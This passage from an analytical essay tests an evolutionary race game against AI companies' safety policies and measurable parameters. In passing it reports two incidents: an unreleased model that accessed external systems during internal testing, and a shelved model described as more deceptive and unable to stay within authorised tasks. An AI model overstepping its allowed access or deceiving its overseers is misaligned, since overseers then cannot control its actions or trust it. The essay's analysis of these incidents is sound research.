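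The race game has only two actions, so it cannot represent this kind of partial response. Such a response would also do a company little good in the short race, where a developer that drops some precautions but remains slower than its rival still loses the entire prize.

OpenAI's recent conduct looks safer than its clause requires. In August it paused its largest planned training run of one type after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

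An Always Safe developer would shelve a model even while rivals kept releasing theirs. A Conditionally Safe developer would do the same if it thought its rivals were being careful, so the two can be told apart only when a rival is visibly careless. The developer may also have had a commercial motive. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, which customers would not want either. Public evidence is also probably lopsided, since a company has reasons to announce a cancelled release and few reasons to announce a test it skipped.

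Copying is even harder to find in this record. OpenAI published its clause ten months before Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment, so Anthropic could have been imitating OpenAI, but both companies faced similar competitors and could have reached similar conclusions separately. Anthropic explains its change by describing a future in which the least careful developers set the pace, which it says has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. By this account, Anthropic loosened its commitment because it expected such rivals to appear, whereas a developer in the imitation model abandons SAFE after comparing itself with an unsafe one.

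Companies also cannot easily see one another's strategies. In the same policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the policy's conditions are met. Audits may help. Six companies accepted safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, but the accord has no penalties and does not limit speed. Gan treats precautions and speed as separate choices, and finds that requiring every lab to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, up from 5, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, but the labs use the extra safety to race faster. The race game leaves out this response because its SAFE strategy means being both slower and more careful.

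### Which numbers could be measured

The cost and speed of safe development are the easiest to measure, at least from inside a company. eWeek reports that OpenAI estimates its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. If progress is proportional to computing power, skipping this one precaution gives a speed advantage of 1.2. If quadrupling computing power only doubles progress, as Gan assumes, the advantage is about 1.1. Both are well below the standard value of 1.5, though a full estimate would also include delays and cancelled releases.

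A better estimate of speed (s) would change the result only moderately. At s = 1.1, SAFE is evolutionarily stable above a setback probability of 0.545, compared with 0.667 at s = 1.5. The threshold cannot fall below 0.5 in the simplified game, because a developer with even the slightest lead wins the whole prize instead of the half it would get from a tie. An estimate of how often a small lead decides a market would be more useful.

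Developers are easy to count once the population is defined. If it includes only the handful at the frontier, the much stricter thresholds for small populations apply. The length of the race is less clear. Han and colleagues point out that detected unsafe conduct might lengthen the race, and that general AI may require the results of several races rather than one.

Company documents give some evidence about mutation rates. Anthropic lists eight revisions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, one of which removed the unilateral commitments. That gives a rough idea of how often a company changes course, but the model's mutation rate is how often it does so at random, and Anthropic gave reasons for its changes.

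The expected life of a safety convention depends heavily on selection intensity (β), which is nearly impossible to estimate for real AI companies. In the earlier example with five unsafe developers, a safe developer that compares itself with them switches with probability 0.53 at β = 0.01. To distinguish that from a probability of 0.5, a researcher would need to observe more than a thousand such comparisons. Five companies that each reviewed their strategy twice a year would provide ten a year at most. Laboratory experiments provide more data, but on volunteers playing for small sums.

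Records of lawsuits, recalls and security breaches could eventually give a setback probability for ordinary failures. No such record exists for a catastrophe, so modellers rely on judgement. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 per cent from surveys of researchers, while Gan uses a range of 25 to 75 per cent. If these were setback probabilities in the standard short race, 15 and 25 per cent would put developers in the innovation zone, where they earn more if everyone is unsafe. At 75 per cent, a safety convention could resist an unsafe minority of up to 40 per cent. However, these figures cannot simply stand in for p_r, because they are probabilities of a disaster that everyone shares, while p_r measures what a developer risks losing alone.
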